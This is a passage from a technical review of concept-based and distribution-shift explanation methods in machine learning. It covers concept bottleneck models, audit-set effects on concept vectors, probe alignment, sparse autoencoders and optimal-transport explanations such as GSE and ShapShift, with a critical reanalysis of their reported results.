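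The provisional labels also limit how much the method can improve accuracy. The adapted accuracy of 60.7% is almost the same as the 61.1% of one of the two predictors that supply the labels. On some other shifts, adaptation made a good bottleneck worse. For example, one model's accuracy on tissue images from a new hospital fell from 95.0% to 92.5%.

### Separating faults of the model from faults of the data

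When a bottleneck fails on real photographs, it is hard to tell whether the architecture, the concept list or the labels caused the failure. Skirzyński and colleagues address this by using generated data for which they know the true rule. In one task, a model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. The robots' feet come in ten shapes, five pointed and five flat. The training pictures contain only six of these shapes and the test pictures contain all ten, so the distribution shift has a known cause.

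The researchers trained the same kind of bottleneck with two lists of concepts. One list contained the concepts in the true rule, including whether a foot is pointed or flat. The other replaced this concept with the six foot shapes an annotator would have seen in the training pictures. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy.

| Concept list | Before corrections | All concepts corrected | Corrected, familiar feet | Corrected, unfamiliar feet |
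|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts of the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 93% | 91% |
| Six foot shapes seen in training | 77.6% | 85.7% | 92% | 77% |

With the right list, the bottleneck outperforms the ordinary network once its concepts are corrected, and it does almost as well on unfamiliar feet as on familiar ones. With the narrower list, it does worse than the ordinary network even when every concept is correct, because a robot with an unfamiliar foot gets "no" for all six shapes, and those labels don't record whether the foot is pointed or flat. The fault is in the data, since the architecture is the same in both rows. This result also makes the sharing argument more exact, because "pointed" applies to feet that the model has never seen, while the name of one particular shape doesn't.

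Three more flexible architectures could in principle have recovered the missing concept, because they pass on information beyond the listed concepts. None outperformed the ordinary network on the narrower list, even with perfect corrections, and the researchers traced faults in the models themselves. In the concept embedding model, a probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could identify whether the foot was pointed or flat with 99% accuracy. A probe trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, so the information was present but in a form that a model trained on the familiar feet could not use.

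Robots with nine body parts are much simpler than birds or X-rays, and Skirzyński and colleagues warn that the accuracies may be too optimistic for real data. They expect a finding to carry over to real tasks that share the mechanism behind it. Concept lists are probably often incomplete in practice, because people usually write them after looking at the source data, before they know which groups the target will contain.

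## The case that concept scores describe the audit set

A concept bottleneck model learns its concepts and its predictions from the same training data. Explaining a finished network usually requires a separate dataset, the audit set, because few training sets have concept labels. Critics argue that the explanation largely reflects which properties occur together in the audit set. The hooked-bill example shows that this can happen, and experiments on real networks give some idea of how serious it is.

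### One classifier, two audit sets

A simple way to test the claim is to explain the same network twice, using a different audit set each time. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) did this with a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The audit sets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103, both labeled for objects and their parts.

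For each scene, the paper's simplest method fits a logistic regression that predicts the network's answer from the objects labelled in the photograph, without using the network's activations. A penalty keeps most objects out of the formula, and those with the largest coefficients form the explanation. The table shows five of the ten scenes.

| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
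|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

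Of the ten pairs of lists, eight have exactly one label in common and two have none. An analyst using ADE20k would conclude that the network recognises a cornfield by its field and plants, while one using Pascal would get an explanation that includes dogs. Vocabulary may account for part of the difference, because an explanation can only include labelled objects and the two datasets use partly different labels, such as "autobus" in one and "bus" in the other.

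Ramaswamy and colleagues also used NetDissect, which labels each neuron with the concept that activates it most distinctively. According to the main text, 60 of 123 neurons got very different labels from the two audit sets, though the number is 69 in the appendix. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so both labels could be right, but only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of their concepts.

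For concept vectors, the researchers compared the same 32 concepts in both datasets, which largely avoids the vocabulary problem. The probes worked well, with an average AUC (the probability that a probe ranks a random photograph with the concept above a random one without it) of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.078 in the text and 0.087 in the accompanying figure's table.

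This doesn't show that correlated objects caused all of the disagreement. The layer has 512 neurons, and in 512 dimensions, independent errors in two vectors are nearly perpendicular. If each vector is a shared part plus an independent error, a similarity of 0.08 means the squared length of the error is more than 11 times that of the shared part. Such large errors could come from different correlations in the two datasets or from too few photographs. Fitting two vectors on separate halves of ADE20k would help distinguish these causes. The difference matters because collecting more photographs of the same kind only reduces sampling error.

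Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the concept lists differ because the datasets' distributions differ. They give the example of dogs, which appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images. This could explain much of the difference in the lists. The part of ADE20k used to fit the explanations has only about 60 photographs with dogs, so keeping "dog" would do little to improve the regression's fit, whatever the network does.

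Frequency is a weaker explanation for the vectors. In the hooked-bill example, the direction of the difference-of-means vector depended on the backgrounds, not on how common hooked bills were. A difference in bedroom pictures, noted in the paper's appendix, is probably more relevant. Pascal's tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, whereas ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. A vector for "bed" would therefore pick up different co-occurring features in each dataset.

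An experiment in the appendix better isolates the effect of the audit set. The researchers reset the network's last layer and retrained it on Pascal images to reproduce the original network's answers. The original layer would have matched every answer, but the retrained layer matched only 63.7%, or 75.7% when they used ADE20k. Since the rest of the network stayed the same, most of the shortfall must come from the photographs. Explanations restricted to labelled objects use even less information.

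These results cover one scene classifier and two datasets, but *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence in a skin-cancer network. A probe's score for an artefact rose as the artefact became more correlated with melanoma in the audit set, even though the artefact was absent from the training data.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing an audit set that resembles the network's training data. This should help with the dogs in the cornfield, but it won't help with a spurious correlation that was already in the training data. An audit set that matched the Waterbirds training photographs would have water behind 95% of the waterbirds, so the vector for "hooked bill" would probably still lean towards water. To separate the bill from the water, the audit set has to pair waterbirds with water less often than the training data does.

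### Probes that never saw the concept

A probe is more likely to use a concept's surroundings if the concept is hard to recognise. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many concepts are. On a version of average precision that adjusts for how common each category is, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. The five most important concepts in one explanation of "bathroom" were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder to recognise than bathrooms. A probe for "toilet" might therefore work partly by recognising bathrooms. The comparison somewhat favours the scenes, though, because their scores come from a whole network trained on scenes, while the concept scores come from linear classifiers added to an existing network.

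Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested directly how much a probe can achieve from surroundings and look-alikes. They used an image classifier with 1,000 categories and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, buildings and horses. For "horse", the procedure is:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without.
2. Apply it to more photographs without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as having one.
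3. Train a new probe to distinguish these 50 false positives from other photographs without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same held-out photographs, half of which do contain horses.

No photograph used to train the new probe contains a horse. Probes trained this way still averaged 74% accuracy across all 148 concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The vectors from the two kinds of probe had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

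The accuracy result is strong evidence that a probe can do well without isolating its concept. The similarity between the two vectors is weaker evidence, because the new probe's positive examples are photographs that scored highly on the ordinary probe, which would tend to make the vectors agree whatever the ordinary probe had learned. False positives also don't always come from the background. A probe could mistake a cow for a horse because both have four legs and a hide, not only because both stand in pastures, and a probe that responds to the legs has learned something about horses.

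Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of metric for alignment, their term for whether a vector captures the intended concept. "Hard accuracy" is a probe's accuracy on test photographs whose backgrounds have been replaced with random pictures that don't contain the concept. The segmentation score is the fraction of the positive evidence for a concept that comes from inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's output changes, relative to the change in the activations, when the picture is flipped, its colour is removed, noise is added or the background is replaced.

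The table shows the first two metrics for several kinds of probe. A "position-free" probe uses the same weights everywhere in the image, so it can't learn that a concept usually appears in one place.

| Probe | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.16 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.14 |
| Trained on object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.23 |
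| Trained on object outlines, position-free | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.23 |
| Average of classifier and outline vectors, position-free | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.21 |

With random backgrounds, the ordinary classifier is only five points better than guessing. The unusual test pictures probably cause some of this drop in accuracy, since even the probes trained on outlines reach only about 60%. But those probes lose much less accuracy than the classifier when the background changes, which suggests that the classifier relies heavily on backgrounds.

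The robustness scores are all above 0.9, but a random vector would also score close to 1, because almost any change in the activations is nearly perpendicular to it in a space with so many dimensions.

Heatmaps revealed some unexpected cues. The evidence for "building", for example, often came from the upper corners of the picture, where the probe may have been detecting the sky. Position-free probes showed this pattern much less.

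More training data helped the classifier but not the difference of means. If 99 of 100 pictures of a concept share a background, the one exception hardly affects the average, but a classifier can adjust to it.

The same paper also gives evidence that ordinary vectors capture at least part of their concept. The researchers computed TCAV scores for "dog" across all 1,000 categories, 117 of which are dog breeds. Moving the activations along the vector raised the output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, and for most other categories close to 50% of the time. A vector that represented only lawns and sofas would probably have produced high scores for many other categories as well. The result depended on the layer, since several late layers showed no clear peak for dogs.

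### Forcing concept vectors apart

Erogullari and colleagues try to separate concepts such as "beard" and "necktie" by fitting all the vectors together, with a penalty on pairs that are not perpendicular. Their objective is

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV measures how well the vectors fit their own concept labels. Each row of C is a concept vector of length one, so the entries of CCᵀ are the cosine similarities between pairs of vectors. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second term is therefore zero when all the vectors are perpendicular, and α sets the weight of this term.

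For the 40 attributes in the celebrity pictures, the penalty worked best with α between about 0.0001 and 1, where average detection improved slightly. Larger values greatly reduced detection.

In one network, detection improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". "Young" probably got worse because the list also includes grey hair, a receding hairline and bags under the eyes, which are all clues to age. A vector for "young" that has to be perpendicular to the vectors for these concepts captures less of the information they provide about age.

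Erogullari and colleagues then checked whether the new vectors isolated their concepts better. In an image generator, moving a face's internal representation along the original "necktie" vector also added a moustache or glasses. The new perpendicular vector added the tie with much less of this side effect.

They also tested artificial concepts by putting a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, then adding a white box to half the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. The original timestamp vector partly responded to the box. Subtracting activations along this vector slightly reduced the harm from the timestamp, but clearly lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Subtracting along the perpendicular vector instead gave good accuracy on both clean and timestamped pictures.

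A timestamp and a box are unrelated objects that happened to occur together. Other concepts are related by their meaning, and the penalty can remove that relationship from their vectors. For example, the celebrity attributes include both "goatee" and "no beard". Adding a goatee to a face should make "no beard" less likely, so the two vectors should point in partly opposite directions, and making them perpendicular would hide this.

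The distortion can be large. Suppose a network represents two concepts by directions 60 degrees apart, and its output rises at rate 1 along one of them. Adding the other concept then raises the output at rate cos 60° = 0.5. If the penalty turns each vector by 15 degrees to make a right angle, the reported rate is cos 75° = 0.26, about half the true rate.

Erogullari and colleagues offer a targeted version that strengthens or relaxes the penalty for chosen pairs of concepts. This helps if the analyst already knows which concepts are related and which merely occur together in her data, but she can't determine this from the similarity of their vectors. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also caution that the penalty may do little to identify the right vectors unless the analyst trains many vectors jointly, because a space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular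 ones.

### How much correlation can a probe tolerate?

The evidence so far shows that correlations can distort a concept vector, but not how strong they have to be. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the strength in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used a grammar to generate sentences with four known concepts: voice, tense, sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They made a pair of values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together increasingly often in the probes' training data. The language models they probed, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stayed the same.

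A good probe's output should follow its own concept equally closely at every level of correlation. The ordinary linear probes did this up to a correlation of about 0.5. They got worse above that but were still the most accurate method up to 0.9.

Mueller and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, which learn without concept labels to express a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. One type, SpADE, was also steady up to a correlation of about 0.5, and another, the SSAE, was steady up to a perfect correlation of 1.0. The SSAE learns from the differences in activations between pairs of sentences whose concepts change. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions, so this result depends on the SSAE's assumptions about such changes. The SSAE was less accurate than the probes over most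 of the range of correlations.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that, with the best architecture, spurious correlations may not be a concern unless they are nearly complete. This seems too optimistic for photographs. In the hooked-bill example with balanced proportions, a correlation of 0.5 gives the linear discriminant 0.03 units of water for each unit of hooked bill when the noise variance is 0.01, and 0.42 units when it is 1. Generated sentences are probably closer to the low-noise case, because a few words determine the tense or voice. An object in a cluttered photograph is often much harder to identify. The threshold of 0.5 therefore applies to four simple concepts in two fairly small language models and shouldn't be used as a general safety limit.

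The researchers also tested whether changing a feature affects only its own concept. They increased the autoencoder feature that best matched each concept and measured the effects with probes on the model's last layer. The intended concept usually became stronger, but many others changed too. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the total change in the others. It averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the autoencoder and model, so the unintended changes together were typically larger than the intended one.

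The pattern was similar whether the correlation in the training sentences was 0.1 or 0.9, so that correlation is unlikely to be the main cause. The language models may have learned to connect these concepts from ordinary text, where they are related. If so, an explanation that shows this connection is partly right about the model, and not every overlap comes from the audit set. However, the intervention set each feature to five times its maximum value in the training data, and a change that strong may have caused side effects that smaller changes would not.

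When the researchers increased two features together, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the individual effects. Features can therefore each affect several concepts without interacting with each other. This is another reason not to assume that perpendicular vectors have separate effects on the output.

### Features found in one kind of text

Sparse autoencoders don't need concept labels, but their features can depend on which text is used. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case study by Kissane and colleagues of a feature linked to a language model's refusals. The feature came from chat-formatted data and did not generalise when the same model received web text.

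This doesn't happen with every concept. Mueller and colleagues found that publicly available autoencoders, trained on large collections of natural text, identified the four concepts in their generated sentences about as well as most autoencoders trained on those sentences. The difference may arise because tense and sentiment occur in almost any text, while refusals occur mostly in chats.

Even a concept that occurs often can be ambiguous. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data include male doctors but no female doctors and no other men. A neuron that activates for these doctors and makes the model choose a masculine word in Spanish could represent either the profession or the sex. If it represents the profession, the model is guessing a person's sex from their job, but if it represents the sex, the model may just be translating correctly. Even many more sentences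 about male doctors would not show which one it represents, but a few about women doctors and men in other jobs could.

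## The case for building groups into the explanation

Concept vectors and bottleneck models help explain a model. But when a diagnostic model starts to fail at a new hospital, doctors may first want to know how the new patients differ from the old ones. A shift explanation tries to answer this by comparing the two datasets.

An explanation that maps source data to target data can fit well overall and still match men in the source with women in the target. Stein, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift*, call these mismatches group irregularities and argue that a method should account for groups when constructing the explanation. Their proposal draws on earlier work that treats a shift as movement of data points. For images, their method also describes the movement in words, as concept-based shift detection does.

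### Detecting a shift with concepts

A simple way to describe a shift is to list the concepts that have changed. In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) do this with a concept bottleneck model trained on the source. They use it to predict the concepts in source and target images, then test for each concept whether the two sets of predictions differ. They report a shift if at least one concept differs significantly, and rank the concepts by a "concept shift score", a concept's test statistic divided by the sum of the statistics for all concepts. For example, if the statistics for shape, scale and position are 6, 3 and 1, shape has a score of 60%.

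Wijaya and colleagues tested this on generated pictures of simple shapes, in which they could change one property at a time. They compared the concept-based method with an older approach that looks for changes in an ordinary classifier's label predictions. Comparing the classifier's final answers never revealed a change in the shapes' size, and comparing its exact output probabilities revealed it only sometimes, with large samples. A classifier that only has to name a shape probably keeps little information about its size. The concept-based method detected the change and ranked size first among the concepts.

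These pictures are an easy case because their collection includes every combination of properties, so no concept is correlated with another. Photographs of people are harder. If the share of men rises, beards, neckties and short hair all become more common, and the ranking would list three concepts although only one group has grown.

Testing concepts one at a time can also miss a shift. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds and half the backgrounds are water, in both the source and the target. In the source, 95% of birds are on their matching background, but in the target only 50% are. "Waterbird" and "water" are each as common in the target as in the source, yet this kind of shift causes many of the errors on Waterbirds.

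### Moving the source onto the target

In *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, Kulinski and Inouye (2022) define a shift explanation as a map that moves every source point so that the results resemble the target. The simplest map moves every point by the difference between the two datasets' averages.

Many different maps can turn one dataset into another. Kulinski and Inouye prefer those that move the points as little as possible, an approach known as optimal transport. This approach also gives a measure of how far apart two datasets P and Q are, the squared Wasserstein distance W²(P, Q). If P and Q have the same number of points, W²(P, Q) is the smallest average squared distance between partners that can be achieved by pairing each point in P with a different point in Q.

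Without restrictions, the best map can move every point differently, which makes it about as hard to read as the data. Kulinski and Inouye therefore restrict the map in one of two ways. K-sparse transport lets the map change only k features. K-cluster transport divides the source into K clusters and moves all the points in a cluster by the same amount. To find the clusters, they first pair source and target points by optimal transport and then group similar pairs.

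They measure the fit with PercentExplained, or PE, where M(P) is the source after the move:

PE = 1 − W²(M(P), Q) / W²(P, Q)

PE is 100% if the moved source matches the target exactly, 0% if it is as far from the target as before, and negative if it is farther away.

One example used census data with men as the source and women as the target. The share of people earning more than $50,000 was about 20 percentage points lower among women. K-cluster transport with four clusters showed that, in a cluster of middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, this share fell from nearly 100% among men to 38% among women. However, income was one of the features used to form the clusters, so this cluster consists mainly of men who already had high incomes and doesn't represent all middle-aged men with degrees.

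Kulinski and Inouye also warn that people may read these maps as causal when they probably show only correlations, and that the result depends on how each feature is scaled.

### A map that changes people's sex

Stein and colleagues used the same census data, known as Adult, but with low earners as the source and high earners as the target. On a subset of the data, ordinary K-cluster transport had a high PE overall, 87%, but only 73.6% for women. The map also changed the sex of 24.5% of the low earners. In one cluster of mostly men, it subtracted 1 from the feature "sex", which made the cluster mostly women.

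The ordinary method allows this because it compares the two datasets as wholes, so a low-earning man who has become similar to a high-earning woman counts as a good match. Explanations of models can have a related problem, in which a simple approximation of the model may be accurate on average but less accurate for some groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call this a "fidelity gap".

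Group-aware Shift Explanations (GSE), the method Stein and colleagues proposed, instead changed the cluster's education and age but not sex. PE for women rose to 81.8%, while overall PE fell only from 87% to 86.6%.

### Optimising for the worst group

For K-cluster transport, Stein and colleagues write the map as M(x) = x + θ_c, where c is the cluster that contains x and θ_c is the move for that cluster. The ordinary version adjusts the moves to maximise overall PE. GSE also calculates PE separately for each group g, comparing low-earning men with high-earning men and low-earning women with high-earning women:

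PE_g = 1 − W²(M(P_g), Q_g) / W²(P_g, Q_g)

Worst-group PE is the lowest of these values, just as worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy across groups. GSE tries to maximize worst-group PE. It still uses one set of moves for everyone, so the explanation doesn't get longer.

For example, suppose men and women are equally common and every person in the source has the value 0 on some feature. In the target, all men have the value 10 and all women have the value 2. The map must move everyone by the same amount, s. Before the move, the squared distance is 100 for men and 4 for women, an average of 52. After the move, it is (10 − s)² for men and (2 − s)² for women, and the overall figure is again the average of the two.

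| Shared move | Overall PE | PE for men | PE for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 36% | 100% |
| 3.33 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 6 | 69% | 84% | −300% |
| 10 | 38% | 100% | −1,500% |

The best overall move is 6, halfway between the two targets, but it increases women's distance from their target from 2 to 4, so their PE is −300%. The best move for the worst group is 3.33, which gives a PE of 56% for both groups and overall. That overall PE is 13 points lower than with a move of 6.

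The example also shows that worst-group PE depends on how far each group had to move. After a move of 6, men and women are both 4 away from their targets, and the women's PE is much lower only because they started closer. An analyst who wanted to minimise the largest remaining distance would choose 6, as the ordinary method does. A percentage seems reasonable here, since "everyone moved by 6" is a poor description of women who moved by 2. But using a percentage also means that a group that has barely changed can determine the explanation for everyone else.

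Neither shared move describes both groups well. Two separate statements, "men moved by 10" and "women moved by 2", would give each group a PE of 100%. Stein and colleagues want one explanation for the whole dataset, which is sensible when there are dozens of groups. With two groups, separate explanations are only slightly longer and may be much more accurate.

Sometimes no shared move helps every group. If the target value for women were −10 instead of 2, any move towards the men's target would take women further from theirs, so the best worst-group PE would be 0%, achieved by not moving at all. The paper's claim that maximising worst-group PE can guarantee that no group's PE approaches zero is therefore too strong.

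The full objective balances the groups against the overall fit. With L = 1 − PE as the loss, GSE minimises

F(L_1, …, L_G) + λL

F combines the losses of the G groups, for example by taking the largest, and λ sets the weight of the overall loss. In the example, if F is the largest loss, the best move is 3.33 for any λ up to 6.5 and gradually approaches 6 as λ increases further. The experiments used a loss for F that Sagawa and colleagues developed for training classifiers, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses.

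Stein and colleagues also introduce two measures that the method doesn't optimise directly. Feasibility is the percentage of source points for which the proposed change is possible in practice. They treat a change of education as feasible, for example, but not a change of sex. Robustness measures how much the explanation changes when the source data change slightly:

‖M(P; θ) − M(P′; θ′)‖ / ‖P − P′‖

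P′ is a slightly altered copy of the source, and θ′ contains the moves fitted to that copy. A lower value is better. In one example on Adult, the original map lowered some people's ages by three years. After a small change to the data, it lowered them by six years and changed women to men. Feasibility fell from 76.7% to 65.0%.

### From pictures to words and back

Moving a point is easy to understand when its features are age and education, but adding a number to a pixel means very little. For images, Stein and colleagues therefore use words as features:

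1. A captioning model describes each source and target picture.
2. The method counts how often each of 50 words occurs in each caption.
3. K-cluster transport finds a change in the word counts for each cluster, such as "horns" −2 and "spiky" +2.
4. The method edits the source captions accordingly, and an image generator turns them back into pictures.

In this example, the source cluster was mostly antelopes. The ordinary explanation removed "horns" and added "spiky", which moved them towards porcupines and so matched hoofed mammals with rodents. GSE moved the same cluster towards horses, which are also hoofed, and the generated pictures clearly showed horses.

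The word changes are easy to read, but they leave out anything the captions don't mention. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that word counts also lose the context in which a word appeared. A picture generated from a caption differs from the original even if nobody edits the caption, so some of the distance between the moved pictures and the target may come from the generator. Running the unedited captions through the generator would show how much.

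### Results on four datasets

The main comparison covers four datasets, each with its own groups:

- Adult compares low earners with high earners, grouped by sex.
- Breast compares cell measurements from benign and malignant tumours. It has three groups based on the ratio of the squared cell radius to the cell area.
- Civil Comments compares toxic with non-toxic online comments, grouped by whether a comment has the label "female".
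- ImageNet compares photographs of different kinds of mammals, grouped into rodents and hoofed mammals.

The table shows the results for K-cluster transport, with the ordinary method before each arrow and GSE after it. The last two columns measure robustness, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Overall PE | Worst-group PE | Feasible | Average robustness | Worst-case robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
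| Adult | 24.9% → 24.3% | 6.1% → 21.9% | 84.7% → 100% | 78.2 → 66.5 | 313 → 298 |
| Breast | 85.4% → 84.5% | 53.3% → 73.2% | 58.5% → 58.5% | 437 → 252 | 325,675 → 349,550 |
| Civil Comments | 12.7% → 6.2% | 3.9% → 6.2% | 57.5% → 61.8% | 1.61 → 1.39 | 17.2 → 17.4 |
| ImageNet | 4.5% → 12.3% | −16.6% → −4.7% | 21.0% → 48.6% | 19.7 → 18.2 | 24.2 → 17.8 |

GSE does best on Adult, where it more than triples worst-group PE while barely lowering overall PE. But overall PE is only about 25% on the full dataset, compared with 87% on the subset in the earlier example, so neither method explains most of the difference between low and high earners in the full dataset.

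On Breast, worst-group PE rises by 20 points, again with little downside. Feasibility doesn't change, although the paper says GSE always makes explanations more feasible.

The result on Civil Comments is less favourable. Overall PE falls by half, which the paper describes as a slight loss. Worst-group PE rises by 2.4 points, but the reported uncertainty for the GSE figure is 5.9 points, so there may be no real improvement. The shared moves probably cause much of the problem. When Stein and colleagues let every comment move separately, which doesn't summarise anything, GSE raised worst-group PE from 74.7% to 94.6%, while overall PE fell only from 99.9% to 94.6%.

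On ImageNet, worst-group PE improves but stays negative, so for at least one group the explanation still makes the fit worse than doing nothing. More than half the changes are still infeasible. The rise in overall PE is surprising, because the ordinary method tries to maximise overall PE. A likely reason is that both methods fit their moves to caption words, while the researchers measured PE on a neural network's representations of the images. The ordinary method's overall PE is also very uncertain, at 4.5% plus or minus 6.4 points.

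The average robustness score, where lower is better, improves on all four datasets, most on Breast, where it falls by 42%. However, each average comes from only three altered copies of the data. The worst-case figures come from 100 copies, and the worst value for the ordinary method on Breast is 325,675. Even if the other 99 values were zero, the average over those 100 copies would be 3,257, more than seven times the reported average of 437. The three copies evidently didn't include an extreme case, so the 42% improvement is not reliable. Worst-case robustness gets worse on Breast and, very slightly, on Civil Comments.

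In the paper's introduction, Stein and colleagues claim improvements of up to 28% in feasibility and 42% in robustness. In the abstract of a workshop version from the same year, they give maximums of 20% and 25%.

No independent test or use of GSE seems to have appeared since 2023. The evidence for GSE therefore comes from the original experiments, although later research on shift explanations is relevant to some of its assumptions.

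### Feasibility and the choice of groups

The feasibility results are weaker evidence than they seem because the researchers score feasibility with the same groups that GSE optimises. On Adult, a change is feasible if a person's sex stays the same. When GSE compares low-earning men with high-earning men, everyone in the target group is a man, so changing "sex" moves points away from their targets. GSE therefore penalises the same changes that count as infeasible, so a score of 100% is not surprising.

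An analyst could get the same score by preventing the map from changing "sex". The published comparison tests GSE only against the ordinary version of each method, so it doesn't show how much GSE adds beyond this rule. GSE might still add something, because men and women can also differ in how their age or education has to change.

A fairer test would score feasibility on features not used to define the groups. Age is an obvious candidate because people can't get younger, yet a change that lowers someone's age by three years counts as feasible on the Adult dataset.

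On the Breast dataset, it is not clear why changes between groups should be infeasible. The ratio that defines the groups depends on the shape of a cell and would be 1/π for a perfect circle. Cell shape may help distinguish malignant from benign tumours, and if it does, a good explanation should be allowed to change it.

The analyst also has to choose the groups in advance. A map that keeps men and women apart can still mix age or ethnic groups. Stein and colleagues found that GSE is sensitive to this choice, which they blame for the cases where worst-case robustness declined. Without group labels, they used clusters of similar sentences in Civil Comments as groups, but worst-group PE for K-cluster transport rose only from 2.6% to 3.8%.

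Even a feasible change is not necessarily good advice. Stein and colleagues suggest that explanations on Adult could help people understand how to increase their income, but nobody in the data moved from the low-earning group to the high-earning group. If the map adds two years of education, that means high earners have more education. The causal warning from Kulinski and Inouye applies here, because two more years might not raise a particular person's income.

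### Groups that grow or shrink

Transport maps describe how points move, so they are awkward when the main change is in the size of the groups. *What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) shows this with six simulated clusters arranged in a circle and target clusters on a circle with twice the radius. When all the clusters were the same size, K-cluster transport recovered the outward movement almost perfectly. When the target clusters had different sizes, optimal transport had to pair some points with points from another cluster, and the resulting map was impossible to interpret.

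This supports the case for groups. If an analyst labelled the six clusters as groups, GSE would compare each one with its own counterpart, whatever their sizes, and should find the outward movement again, but it wouldn't report that the sizes had changed. Babbar and colleagues describe both changes by selecting typical examples and reporting what share of each dataset lies near each example and how far away the points are on average.

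In a pure subpopulation shift, only the group sizes change. Suppose 80% of the source and 50% of the target are men, but men and women are otherwise the same in both. The rise in the share of women from 20% to 50% then explains the whole shift. A transport map can express this only by changing the sex of 30% of the people in the source. GSE discourages such changes but has no other way to describe the shift. Since W²(P_g, Q_g) is zero for both groups, PE_g would require division by zero. In real samples, this distance is small but not zero, so almost any move gives a large negative PE.

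Weights would describe this shift better. Counting each man 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each woman 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times makes the source match the target without changing any individual.

A map that changes people's sex may therefore have matched the wrong people, or it may reflect a real difference in the proportions of men and women. Both are probably true for the Adult dataset. Women are less likely to be high earners, so the proportion of women differs between the source and the target. GSE leaves this difference out of the explanation, but someone studying income inequality would want to know about it.

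Alternatively, the analyst can set how many points cross from one group to another. *Optimal Transport under Group Fairness Constraints* (2026) describes a method that finds the optimal pairing with these numbers fixed. The paper is about fair matching, for instance between students and schools, but the same constraint could keep a shift explanation from matching men with women unnecessarily. The numbers must add up to the group sizes, so with 80% men in the source and 50% in the target, at least 30% of the points must still cross. An explanation could report this minimum as the change in proportions and treat any further crossing as a mismatch.

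Another option is to drop the shared move and divide the Wasserstein distance itself among groups, features or concept-like directions in the data, as Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025) do in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*. In the earlier example with targets at 10 and 2, the squared distances are 100 and 4. Under their rule for squared distances, 96% of the total distance would come from pairs that involve target men and 4% from pairs that involve target women. This avoids the compromise between 6 and 3.33, but the method starts from an ordinary optimal pairing, so it can still pair a man with a woman.

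### Explaining the data or the model

All these methods explain a difference between datasets, which may have little to do with a change in a model's predictions. Suppose every input has two features, a and b, and the shift increases a by 1 and b by 10. The squared distance is 1² + 10² = 101. An explanation that includes only b has a PE of 100/101, or 99%. But if the model uses only a, this explanation accounts for none of the change in its predictions. Adding groups to the explanation doesn't solve this problem, because PE doesn't depend on the model.

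*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) instead explains the change in a model's average prediction. A decision tree divides the data into subgroups. For a loan model, the tree might first separate applicants who have a job from those who don't, and then separate the employed applicants by income. The method switches the proportions at each split from their source values to their target values and calculates how much the average prediction changes. Since the effect of one switch can depend on the others, the method averages each switch's effect over all combinations of the others, which gives its Shapley value.

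This method can describe groups that grow or shrink because it works with proportions and doesn't move any points. It also reports how much of the change in predictions the proportions don't explain. In one example, a model's rate of malignant tumour predictions was 25 percentage points lower for later cases than for earlier ones. Most of this drop came from growth in a single subgroup, the cases with low values for the feature "normal nucleoli".

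Bewley and colleagues tested ShapShift on 250 shifts between American states and years in census data. On average, it left less than 6% of the change in predictions unexplained. They also adapted K-cluster transport to the same task by calculating how much each cluster's move changed a neural network's predictions. The median correlation between each method's scores and the effects of actually making the changes was 0.998 for ShapShift and 0.875 for K-cluster transport.

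K-cluster transport was not designed for this task. The researchers also checked each method with its own kind of change, reweighting the data for ShapShift and moving points for K-cluster transport. The difference in correlation is therefore only a rough guide. The comparison didn't include a group-aware version, so it doesn't show whether GSE would have done better.

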